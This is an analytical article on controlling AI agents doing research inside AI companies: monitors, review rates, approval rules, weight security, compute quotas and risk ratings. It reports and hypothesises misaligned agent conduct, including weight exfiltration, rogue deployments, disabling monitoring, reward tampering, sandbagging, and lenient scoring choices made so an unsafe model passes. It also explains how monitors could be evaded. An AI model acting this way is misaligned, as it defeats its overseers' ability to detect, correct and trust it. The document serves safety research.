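| Two, with a 2% blind spot in common | 2.1% | 34% |
| Two, with identical blind spots | 5% | 64% |

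The number of reviewers matters less than how different they are. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrow review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", which is one reason to use several of them instead of a single general reviewer. Giving each agent its own task and context should help with some mistakes. For example, an agent that looks only for leaked passwords won't get distracted by a complicated redesign. But if the agents all run on Claude models, they had similar training on code and may well miss the same flaws.

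How independent AI reviewers are of the agent whose code they check depends on the threat. Clinton's article lists the threats its controls address: agents that an outsider has compromised or misled, poisoned third-party software, and a larger number of ordinary vulnerabilities. If a web page with hidden instructions misleads the agent that writes a change, reviewers without that page in their context are unaffected, so separate contexts give real independence. A misaligned model is a harder case, because the same model, or a closely related one, could both write and review the change. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them.

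Anthropic takes some precautions that apply to both cases. New AI reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they post comments but a person still decides. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past them, and the company treats agents as a new type of insider threat. Human reviewers and fixed tests add more variety than another copy of the same model would, but human reviewers add less if they mainly read a model's summary.

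### How many transcripts people read

Anthropic also checks transcripts, which record what its agents did during a session, for signs of misaligned behaviour. This safety review is separate from code review, in which a reviewer decides whether to accept a change, usually before it takes effect. Transcript monitoring happens after the agent has acted and includes work that never became a pull request, so it may be the main check on unreviewed research code.

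Pistillo and colleagues estimate how much of this activity people see. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, at a rate of one to two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 million and 100 million:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million

People read about 50 of them, or between one in a million and one in two million. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leave out what employees see in their own sessions and in ordinary code review, so they don't mean that people look at only a millionth of what agents do.

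Nearly all the transcripts are presumably routine, so the size of the gap is less worrying than it seems. The important step is the cut from 100,000 flagged transcripts to 50. Software filters out likely false alarms, models summarise the rest, and researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems read the 50 selected. If the company picked those 50 at random, a single serious case would have a one in 2,000 chance of being read, so the chance that a person sees it depends almost entirely on how well the filter and the summaries work.

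Anthropic has tested the monitor, the first stage, more than the later stages. In February, the monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. Anthropic reported four small tests of the monitor that month. It caught 91% of 187 artificial cases of subtle attacks, all 37 cases in a simpler set, 98% of 46 cases in another set, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions. The results are encouraging, but five transcripts is a tiny sample. A monitor that missed 40% of such cases would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The tests didn't cover the next stage, a filter, and in August the company said it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

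The monitors also cover some kinds of work much more thoroughly than others, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One monitor covers all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software, but it is given only the output, not the request. Another is given both, but covers a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. About half of the text that passes through agent software reaches this second monitor at some point. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in the tool traffic with 0.2% coverage. The company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

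A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise was probably more useful than another high score on artificial cases, because the tester had a reason to look for what the designers had overlooked.

OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitors passed one to ten of every 100,000 internal coding sessions to people. That is a larger share than at Anthropic, but the companies count different things, and a larger share could mean either more careful review or more false alarms.

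Reading a transcript helps only if someone acts on it in time. In one case OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's reviews almost always take place within a week, which may be fast enough to find a pattern of poor research but is far too slow to stop a theft. A surge in flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, although a company would surely assign more staff in an emergency.

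### Measuring what reviewers miss

Pistillo and colleagues propose that a company estimate how much sabotage its checks miss by deliberately planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work that agents produce. The company would count what share of the planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It can't calculate this rate from real sabotage, because it doesn't know how much it has missed.

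Other industries already test human checks using cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they inspect real luggage. US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients, and face sanctions if they don't take part. The regulator knows the correct results for the test samples, but the laboratory doesn't. Both tests cover the people and their equipment together, under close to normal working conditions.

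Testing the whole chain matters because moderate losses at each stage compound. Suppose monitoring covers half of the relevant work, the monitor flags 90% of the planted flaws in that work, the filter keeps 80% of those, and a human reader recognises 90% of the flaws that remain. Together, these stages find 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the planted flaws. Code reviewers might catch some of the rest, which is another reason to plant flaws in the work itself and not just feed examples to a monitor.

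Testing so far has focused on automated monitors rather than human reviewers. Apollo Research has inserted failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's automatic reviewer would miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review the cases that monitors escalate, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed a related experiment: a company would instruct a model to sabotage research and measure how often its oversight systems detected the sabotage. They rate the experiment's feasibility as low to moderate because it requires a sealed copy of the company's working environment, which may be less realistic than the original.

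A planted-flaw programme would also have to be fairly large. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rough statistical rule that the upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.25%, the figure for two independent reviewers, would take about 1,200 planted flaws with no misses. Someone has to write each flaw convincingly, track it, and remove it before it reaches a system that people depend on.

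Tests with planted flaws would probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. People pay more attention when they suspect a test, as covert testing at US airports has shown, and AI models also behave differently when they think they are being evaluated. Mixing the planted flaws into everyday work reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model that can tell planted flaws from real ones could report every planted one and be trusted as an excellent reviewer while letting real ones through.

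Planting flaws to test reviewers works best when the flaws are unambiguous. A reviewer who approves code containing a backdoor has clearly missed something. A company could also plant a weak research plan or a slightly misleading analysis, but experienced researchers often disagree about which plans are weak. If a reviewer accepts a mediocre experiment, the company may not be able to tell whether the reviewer missed its weaknesses or just disagreed that it was weak.

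## Extra approval for weights, training runs and compute

A few resources need stronger protection than ordinary files: model weights, training data, the code that scores answers during training, evaluation suites (sets of tests), large blocks of computing power (compute), and the systems that start or stop models. Code review can miss some bad changes to ordinary files because engineers can undo most of them. But engineers can't recall a copy of the weights that has left the company, and they may not notice an altered scoring rule until a model trained with it is already doing research.

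### What a misaligned model could gain

For most of these resources, write access is more dangerous than read access. Weights are the main exception, because a model that can read them can also copy them.

| Resource | Gain from read access | Gain from write access |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy that could run outside the company, beyond its monitoring | A changed model in place of the one people think they are using |
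| Training data and reward code | Knowledge of what training rewards, and so of how to look good | Influence over the goals of the next model |
| Evaluation suites | Advance sight of the questions, and of what a test looks like | Better scores for a dangerous model, or worse ones for a safe rival |
| Large blocks of compute | Knowledge of which jobs are running and where there is spare capacity | Experiments, or copies of a model, that nobody approved |
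| Systems that start or stop models | Warning of a planned shutdown or replacement | Agents running without monitoring, or an end to the jobs that do the monitoring |

Some evidence suggests that a badly trained model would use such access. In August 2026, Anthropic reported deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the study's cybersecurity simulations. Another AI model simulated the tools in those tests, so the tests measure willingness to misbehave more than ability to do so.

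The last row of the table already has a real example. Pistillo and colleagues cite an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

### Approval by a second person, step by step

Suppose Lena's next experiment compares the inner workings of two saved copies of a model. Her agent can write the analysis, but the job has to read the weights. Under multi-party authorisation, two or more people must approve a sensitive action like this. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests to access model weights and other sensitive resources. It has redacted some details, but a typical procedure has five steps.

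First, Lena requests permission to read two named copies of the model's weights for one job, for two hours, and gives her reason. Her colleague Omar can judge this request much more easily than one for "weights access" for the whole project.

Omar, who isn't working on the experiment, then checks whether it needs the weights at all. Many experiments only need the model's answers, which a separate service can supply. His check is worth much less if Lena's agent drafted the request and another copy of the same model summarises it for him.

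If Omar approves, the access system grants access for a limited time. Ideally, the credential goes to the job rather than to the agent and allows reading only those two copies, and the job returns only the results of the comparison.

The system also keeps a log of the request, the approval and every file the job opens. Neither Lena nor the agent should be able to edit this log. If the job opened a third copy of the model, anyone comparing the log with the request could see that.

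Finally, the grant expires automatically after two hours. This keeps access given for a single task from becoming standing access, which Anthropic has reduced across its accounts. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which several people had to approve access to storage that held weights, and grants lapsed unless someone renewed them.

Extra approval works well against an agent that has no good reason to read weights, because a second person hears about the attempt before it succeeds. It is weaker against an agent whose job requires reading them. Omar would approve Lena's request because it is genuine, and he can't see what else the agent might want to do with the two hours.

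Approval also works only for rare events. A training system may load and save weights hundreds of times a day, and no one could usefully approve each request. The company has to give the system permanent permission and require a second approval when someone changes its code. The safety of the most heavily used route to the weights then depends on how well those changes are reviewed.

### Limits on outbound data

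Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. The limit exploits the fact that weights are very large, several terabytes in Anthropic's description. With invented but plausible figures, copying 2 terabytes through a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

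At a gigabyte a second, the same copy would take 33 minutes. The company would want the lowest limit that still allows legitimate work, and it has to apply that limit to the total data leaving the environment, not to each machine separately.

At 10 megabytes a second, copying all the weights would take 56 hours, which is plenty of time to stop a theft if someone is paying attention. In the case OpenAI disclosed in September, people stopped a run less than three hours after the behaviour the monitor flagged. In three hours, a thief could copy 108 gigabytes, or about 5% of the weights. But OpenAI took 54 days to begin stopping the evaluations whose agents had gained unintended internet access. In that time, the same connection could carry about 47 terabytes, enough for 23 copies of the weights. Because the limit only delays a theft, the company still needs an alarm that goes off within the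 56 hours and somebody who responds to it.

A speed limit on outgoing data also doesn't protect small files. A set of secret test questions might take up 20 megabytes and leave in two seconds. The limit doesn't stop a model from running unapproved copies on the company's own computers either, since the weights never leave.

### RAND's security levels and the frameworks that followed

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND. It defines five levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

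On Anthropic's own scale, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards apply to models that could give significant help with the threats the company worries about most, such as biological weapons. The aim for weights is to protect them well against most attackers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said this aim did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders.

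Of the threats that ASL-3 excludes, sophisticated insiders are the most relevant to a misaligned agent. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. If the company applied this definition to software as well as people, any agent working on those systems would fall outside the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop, regardless of its skill.

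ASL-3 therefore seems to fall short of RAND's level 3 on insiders, though the two scales don't match exactly. Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer yet meets a standard that would stop sophisticated insiders, which suggests that the whole industry falls short too, two years after RAND published the scale.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used RAND's security levels since 2025 to recommend how well to protect a model, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead ties security to its own High and Critical capability levels. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer with some combination of outbound limits, multi-party approval, hardware keys, separated networks and central monitoring, but warned that some real developers may lack some of them. A list like this also leaves out the settings, so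 an outbound limit could mean 10 megabytes a second or a gigabyte a second.

### Whether rules for human thieves bind an agent

Anthropic designed its weight security around human attackers. An appendix to its February report lists ten notable controls, and the table compares how most of them would work against an outside thief and against an agent already doing authorised work.

| Control | Against an outside thief | Against an agent already inside |
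|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Slow the theft and make it easier to notice | At least as useful |
| Ban on storing weights outside approved locations | Stops a copy to the thief's own storage | Equally useful |
| Separated networks | Keep an intruder in one part of the system | Useful if the agent's own work is elsewhere |
| Approval by a second employee | Makes one stolen account insufficient | Useful unless the agent's real job needs the weights |
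| Hardware keys and approved devices | Make a stolen password useless | Little use, because the agent runs on an approved device after a person has logged in |
| Ban on unapproved software | Stops malware on employees' devices | Little use, because the company has approved the agent's software |
| Rejection of requests from unknown networks | Makes a stolen token useless elsewhere | Little use, because the agent is on a known network |
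| Central security monitoring | Detects unusual patterns | Uncertain, because the patterns come from human attackers |

Several of these controls rely on distinguishing insiders from outsiders, so they do little against anything the company has already given access. The first two depend on what happens to the data, regardless of who is moving it, so they should constrain an AI agent as much as a person.

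These controls may restrict an AI agent even more than an employee. Anthropic counts physical attacks among the six main routes to its weights. A dishonest engineer could in principle carry a disk out of the building, but an agent would need the network or a person willing to help.

Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge. Anthropic wrote in February that its security systems were aimed at outside attackers and malicious employees but might also limit a misaligned model, and that they had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. This is mildly reassuring, but monitoring may miss a misaligned agent because behavior that would look suspicious in an engineer, such as reading thousands of unfamiliar files at three in the morning, may be part of an agent's normal work.

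By the end of August, Anthropic had added its own models to its list of threats, writing that it now had to deal with the risk of them "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as well as the theft of weights. Much of the security work it described, including blocking outbound traffic by default, doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

### Write access to training and evaluation systems

Limits on outbound data don't prevent harmful changes inside the company. A misaligned agent that altered a reward rule wouldn't move an unusual amount of data, and the change might be only one line long.

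After freezing training environments in April, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required every environment it had fixed to pass a new certification before entering another training run. Rewards and environments must also conform to an agreed specification. These requirements effectively add an extra approval for write access. An agent may still draft a training task, but the task can't affect a model until it passes a check that ordinary research code doesn't face.

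Certifying a task is useful only while the task matches the version that was certified. If an agent can edit the task afterwards, it can run a version that was never approved. A company can prevent this by freezing each certified version and treating any edit as a new submission. This is slower, but easy to enforce with a fixed rule.

Evaluations need a similar separation, because a model may work on a test that it also has to take. Suppose an agent edits the software that runs a safety test, and the next model scores much better than the last. Either the new model or the edited software could explain the higher score. If the company has kept an untouched copy of the old test, it can run both models on both versions. If the new model does better only on the edited version, the edit deserves a close look. The company can make this comparison without working out what the agent intended.

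Read access to tests is harder to restrict. An agent can't repair a broken test without seeing it, and what it learns may end up in documents that later models train on. One option is to keep a second set of test questions that no agent works on, but people would then have to do that work themselves, and companies use agents to save that time.

### Compute quotas

Large blocks of compute matter because they let a model do in days what would otherwise take years. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about 100 years for a single agent. Whoever can start jobs on that scale can put thousands of agents to work on a problem of their choosing.

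Compute also limits AI research itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown that a company would probably make less progress than it does today if it employed all the most brilliant people in the world but had a hundredth of the compute. A misaligned agent with good ideas but no compute would face the same obstacle.

A quota limits how much compute a person, team or agent can use without asking. Lena's agent might get ten chip-hours a day, meaning ten hours on one AI chip or one hour on ten of them. That is enough for small experiments, but anything bigger needs a person's approval.

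But a quota for each agent doesn't limit the total. If each of the 30,000 or so agents running at Anthropic in August could use ten chip-hours a day, together they could use 300,000, enough to keep 12,500 chips running around the clock. A second quota, shared by all the agents on a project, would also limit a large experiment split into many small ones. Pistillo and colleagues similarly propose measuring the compute available to groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as to single agents.

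Software can enforce compute quotas without judging whether an experiment is a good idea. Quotas would make it much harder to run unapproved copies of a large model, which need many chips for a long time, but would do very little to stop an agent from using its approved ten chip-hours on a deliberately uninformative safety experiment.

### Decisions reserved for people

A company can fairly easily require a second approval for access to a file or a block of compute, because the access system detects each request. But some of the most important decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run, release a model to employees, or monitor agents less closely, aren't access requests.

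People still make these choices, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, they also judge which research ideas and results to pursue. Pistillo and colleagues write that the consequential decisions are made by safety and security committees and by senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for scaling policies. This is current practice, and a company could change it at short notice.

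Few public commitments specify which of these decisions humans will still make. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a securities filing of November 2, 2026 that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. By late November it had not said which decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates for extra approval, including large training runs, scaling up experiments, choosing which saved copy of a model to develop further, releasing a model internally or externally, retiring or replacing a model, and weakening oversight. Existing lists of AI research tasks include some of these decisions, such as committing a large amount of compute to a project. The taxonomy by the research group Epoch AI leaves out the decision whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

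Changes to monitoring probably belong at the top of any list of actions that need extra approval. A wasteful training run costs money, but people can see it happening, whereas weaker monitoring makes every later problem harder to notice, including a bad decision about the next training run. Weakening monitoring can also look like routine maintenance, as when an agent proposes to turn off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

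RAND returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues report that the paper treats an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. They also cite it on the importance of what an agent can act on without approval, such as training runs and evaluation suites. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips would need less supervision than one that designs both a new model and its tests, even if both agents run on the same model. In November, Steratore argued in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare for more advanced systems.

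Matching oversight to an agent's autonomy is sensible, but the oversight has to be updated as the autonomy changes. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that safeguards no longer match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. For example, a company might write approval rules for an agent that tidies code, then upgrade the model and end up applying the same rules to an agent that plans experiments. A fixed list of reserved decisions guards against this because it applies however capable or trusted the agent becomes.

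It is difficult to decide whether stopping a model should require a person's approval. Pistillo and colleagues include shutdowns among the decisions a company might reserve for people, and a misaligned agent with the power to stop jobs could end the ones that threaten it. But waiting for a person gives a runaway agent more time, and OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems. A company could address both concerns by letting a monitor or any one authorised employee pause a run, while requiring two people to resume it or to pause the monitor itself. The company would have to accept delays from false alarms.

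### When the agent advises the person who decides

Reserving a decision for people assumes that they will make it themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual belief that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter". The trial in which people sided with their agent 86% of the time tested that assumption directly.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals who work on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end a farm advice programme. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial.

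The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip picked one option, and hidden instructions told the agent to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, could not falsify data, and was supposed to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

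Because of the coin flip, people who ignored the agent would have matched its preference half the time. They matched it 86% of the time. The result is what one would expect if 72% of choices followed the agent whichever way it leaned, and the other 28% agreed with it by luck half the time:

72% + (28% ÷ 2) = 86%

Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when an agent argued against that side than when it agreed.

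The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Agents' assigned preferences about that recommendation shifted it by about 17 points, and the trial was too small to rule out no effect. But their preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this last analysis as exploratory. If it holds up, a company that leaves only the final decision to people may have chosen the wrong step for human control. By the time a chief scientist compares two designs for a training run, an agent may have already chosen the measure, the baseline and the statistical method.

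Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants later recalled most of their own choices correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But when they explained those choices, 77% echoed the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A log of approvers' reasons would therefore be a poor guide to where those reasons came from.

The trial is limited evidence about approvals. Nothing real depended on the outcome, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were always defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. People might resist much more if an agent recommended something plainly dangerous. Working with the agent also had clear benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports a serious-flaw rate of 6% for analyses done with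 AI and 55% for those done without it. A company that banned agents from preparing such decisions might get more independent choices but worse analysis.

A misaligned model, though, might need only defensible options. It would not have to lie if it could tip many close calls in the same direction. A second approver gives limited protection when both approvers rely on the same model. If each followed the model's preference at the trial's rate, independently of the other, both would follow it about 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86).

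According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that the agent either give the best arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Both should help when an honest agent has a preference, but a misaligned agent could still make a slightly weaker case for the side it disliked. Asking for the user's view first may not prevent the agent from swaying them, since the participants who switched sides had already formed a view. It would be safer for one approver to work from the original data without the agent, at least for the few decisions a company has reserved for extra approval.

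Pistillo and colleagues would test approvers as well, by slipping deliberately flawed proposals from agents among real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. They would also have companies describe any case where an agent made a decision reserved for people. Large training runs and model releases are rare, so a company might have only a handful of real proposals a year among which to hide the flawed ones. Senior staff would soon learn to suspect a test, and it could take years to collect enough cases to estimate how often they approve proposals they should reject.

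## How much damage the limits prevent when taken together

Agents usually work under several limits at once, so a gap in one matters less if another covers it. How much damage the limits prevent together depends mainly on the kind of harm. Following one agent through one job is the easiest way to see this.

### One agent under three arrangements

In this invented example, Omar works on the team that tests new models for dangerous behaviour. The company wants to give its staff a new model, so Omar asks an agent to run a safety test of 400 tasks on it. The agent also has to repair the test's scoring code, which keeps crashing, and write a two-page summary for the people who will decide on the release. The agent runs on an older model, which may be misaligned.

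Omar's own permissions go well beyond this job. He can read the new model's weights, change code that every evaluation team shares, add examples to the next model's training data, and start large jobs on the cluster.

With full credentials, the agent can do all of this too. With task permissions, it can read the 400 tasks and their results, edit this test's scoring code, and use up to 200 chip-hours. It queries the new model through a service that returns only answers, so it never needs the weights. With task permissions plus checks, it has the same access, but a reviewer must accept each change to the scoring code, and two people must approve any request for weights, extra compute or changes to monitoring.

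| Harm | Full credentials | Task permissions | Task permissions plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Slowed by the company's limit on outbound data | Blocked | Blocked, and a request for access would alert two people |
| Unapproved running of models | Unaffected | Slowed by the 200 chip-hour quota | Slowed, and easier to detect if the agent asks for more |
| Hidden flaws in shared code | Unaffected | Blocked | Blocked |
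| Tampering with training data | Unaffected | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tampering with this test's scores | Unaffected | Unaffected, because the job includes editing the scoring code | Easier to detect, because a reviewer reads each edit |
| Weak safety research | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Influence on the release decision | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Most of the improvement comes from task permissions, which work without anyone watching the agent. The checks mainly help with the scoring code, which the agent has to edit. This assumes that the permissions work as written. If someone has left a password where the agent can read it, some of the entries marked "blocked" are wrong.

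The bottom two rows don't change at all. Suppose the new model really fails 40 of the 400 tasks, or 10%, and the company won't release a model that fails more than 5%. While repairing the scoring code, the agent has to settle four questions. Does a partly harmful answer count as a failure? Does a harmful step count if the model later reversed it? Must a failure happen twice before it counts? What about failures on confusingly worded tasks? If the agent takes the lenient option each time, and each option excuses a fifth of the remaining failures, the result is:

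40 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 16 failures, or 4%

The model now passes. A reviewer would see four rules that look sensible, some of which Omar might have chosen himself. The agent needed only the permissions the job requires, and nobody could show from the code that it had done anything wrong.

### What permissions can and cannot bound

In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic divides the problem into two parts. To cause harm, a model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. In rough terms:

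chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Permissions affect only whether an attempt at sabotage succeeds. They can reduce the chance of success to nearly zero for acute sabotage, such as stealing model weights. They do little against diffuse sabotage, such as deliberately weak research, because the model only has to do the job less well than it could, and that almost always succeeds. Whether diffuse sabotage happens therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model tries.

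Anthropic acknowledged this in February, writing in a footnote to its *Risk Report* that its argument from safeguards "does not directly address risks from diffuse, simple misaligned actions". Anthropic relied mainly on its evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals and couldn't have hidden such goals from the company's tests to address these risks.

The same report rates how much each factor contributes to the company's confidence. These are its ratings for the six pathways inside Anthropic:

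| Harm | Harmful acts needed | Contribution of the model's apparent lack of harmful goals | Contribution of monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse weak work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tampering with training data | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
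| Theft of weights and independent operation | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Lasting unapproved deployment inside the company | A moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |

Monitoring and safeguards don't get a "strong" rating anywhere in the table. Anthropic also counted its extra security on model weights as only a weak factor against theft. It gave more credit to the chance of noticing an attempt, and to its view that a stolen copy would have difficulty doing irreversible harm.

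Anthropic had some reasons to think that deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by Opus 4.6 would do limited damage. Because people took part in every critical stage of Anthropic's research, the company thought sandbagging was unlikely to make a particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. Training also rewards models for doing well on coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable answers, and the effect of that training probably carries over in part to safety experiments.

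The fourfold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. A safety project that takes a year instead of three months could easily finish too late to matter. Anthropic also expected human involvement to shrink, and it estimated that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development work.

Sandbagging is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic expected that a model doing it regularly would discuss it in its written reasoning often enough for someone to notice. But the model might not need to write anything down when the reason to underperform and the way to do it are both obvious. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, researchers planted odd behaviour in ten versions of an older Claude model, and an automated auditor found it in seven. One of the three it missed passively underperformed at research, which was easy to mistake for ordinary weakness.

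By April, Anthropic had stopped treating restricted access as sufficient even for acute harms. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions that worried the company. Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of the six pathways. This is unsurprising, because a model that works across research, training and security needs a lot of access.

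### Why an acute catastrophe would be difficult

To benefit from stealing its own weights, a model would have to get past the controls on them, send terabytes out of the company unnoticed, and find and pay for computers to run the copy. In February, Anthropic argued that any catastrophe caused by a small number of acts would require a series of subtle and difficult steps like these, and that Opus 4.6 would probably get caught before completing them.

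Much of this argument depends on detection. Anthropic said that a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. To avoid this, a misaligned model could never make a clumsy mistake, give itself away in its written reasoning or guess wrongly about who was watching. Anthropic also expected most routes to catastrophe to take at least a few days to become irreversible, which would give people some time to react.

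One piece of evidence was SHADE-Arena, a test that tells a model to complete an ordinary task and a hidden side task while appearing to work only on the ordinary one. Opus 4.6 completed the side task 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor read its reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning.

An 18% success rate on one task isn't especially reassuring. The argument works because a catastrophe would take several. As a rough illustration, suppose it took three steps, each as hard as a SHADE-Arena side task, and success at one step made no difference to the others:

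0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.6%

At that rate, a model would need about 120 attempts for an even chance of one success, and people would very likely notice some of the failures.

The calculation is also very sensitive to skill. Anthropic listed findings that would cast doubt on its February case, including a new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on a test like this one. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time, so half of that is 41%, which means a success rate of 59%. With three steps:

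0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 21%

The success rate on a single step has roughly tripled, but the chance of completing all three steps has risen about 35-fold. An 18% result for a model from February is therefore weak evidence about the more capable models that Anthropic's staff use now.

The test had other weaknesses, most of which Anthropic itself pointed out. It had no human results for comparison. The company hadn't trained the model specifically for the test, so a more determined effort might have produced a higher score. Another model graded the results, and researchers read only a few of the transcripts. The test also assumed consistent monitoring, which real internal use didn't always have.

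A companion test was meant to study whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing never shows it, but at least once in a much larger deployment. This is closer to what a patient schemer might do, and it is the strategy best suited to acute sabotage. Anthropic couldn't get Opus 4.6 to make a proper effort at the test and had no confidence in the value of the results, so the company was left without a useful measurement of this strategy.

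The argument is also weaker for a rogue deployment than for theft. Anthropic thought several of its staff might notice unexplained use of its chips, because computing power is valuable, but it considered this a weak factor. It also noted that even one successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found in early 2026 that internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, though these would have to stay hidden and accomplish something to do serious harm.

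### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's February 2026 rating was almost identical.

In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company believed the model was better aligned than earlier ones, but it was also much more capable, and staff used it more autonomously. During development, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors didn't pose significant safety risks with this model, but that the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones.

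The August report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. The first of its eight main claims is the most important. It is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims depend on this one, because a clean record is good evidence only if the model can't hide its misbehaviour.

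By the report's reasoning, the risk was still very low. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic settled on "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of that reasoning. Axios names cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. Those incidents fit Mowshowitz's account, because models had done things the company hadn't expected and it had been slow to notice.

The company also rated the risk before it had finished investigating. It said in September that it still planned to assess the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. That assessment appeared on October 23, more than two months after the rating.

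Raising a rating because of uncertainty seems right. If an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be larger than the risk it describes. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the argument gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm if it is sound, but there is a 10% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is 5%:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) ≈ 0.6%

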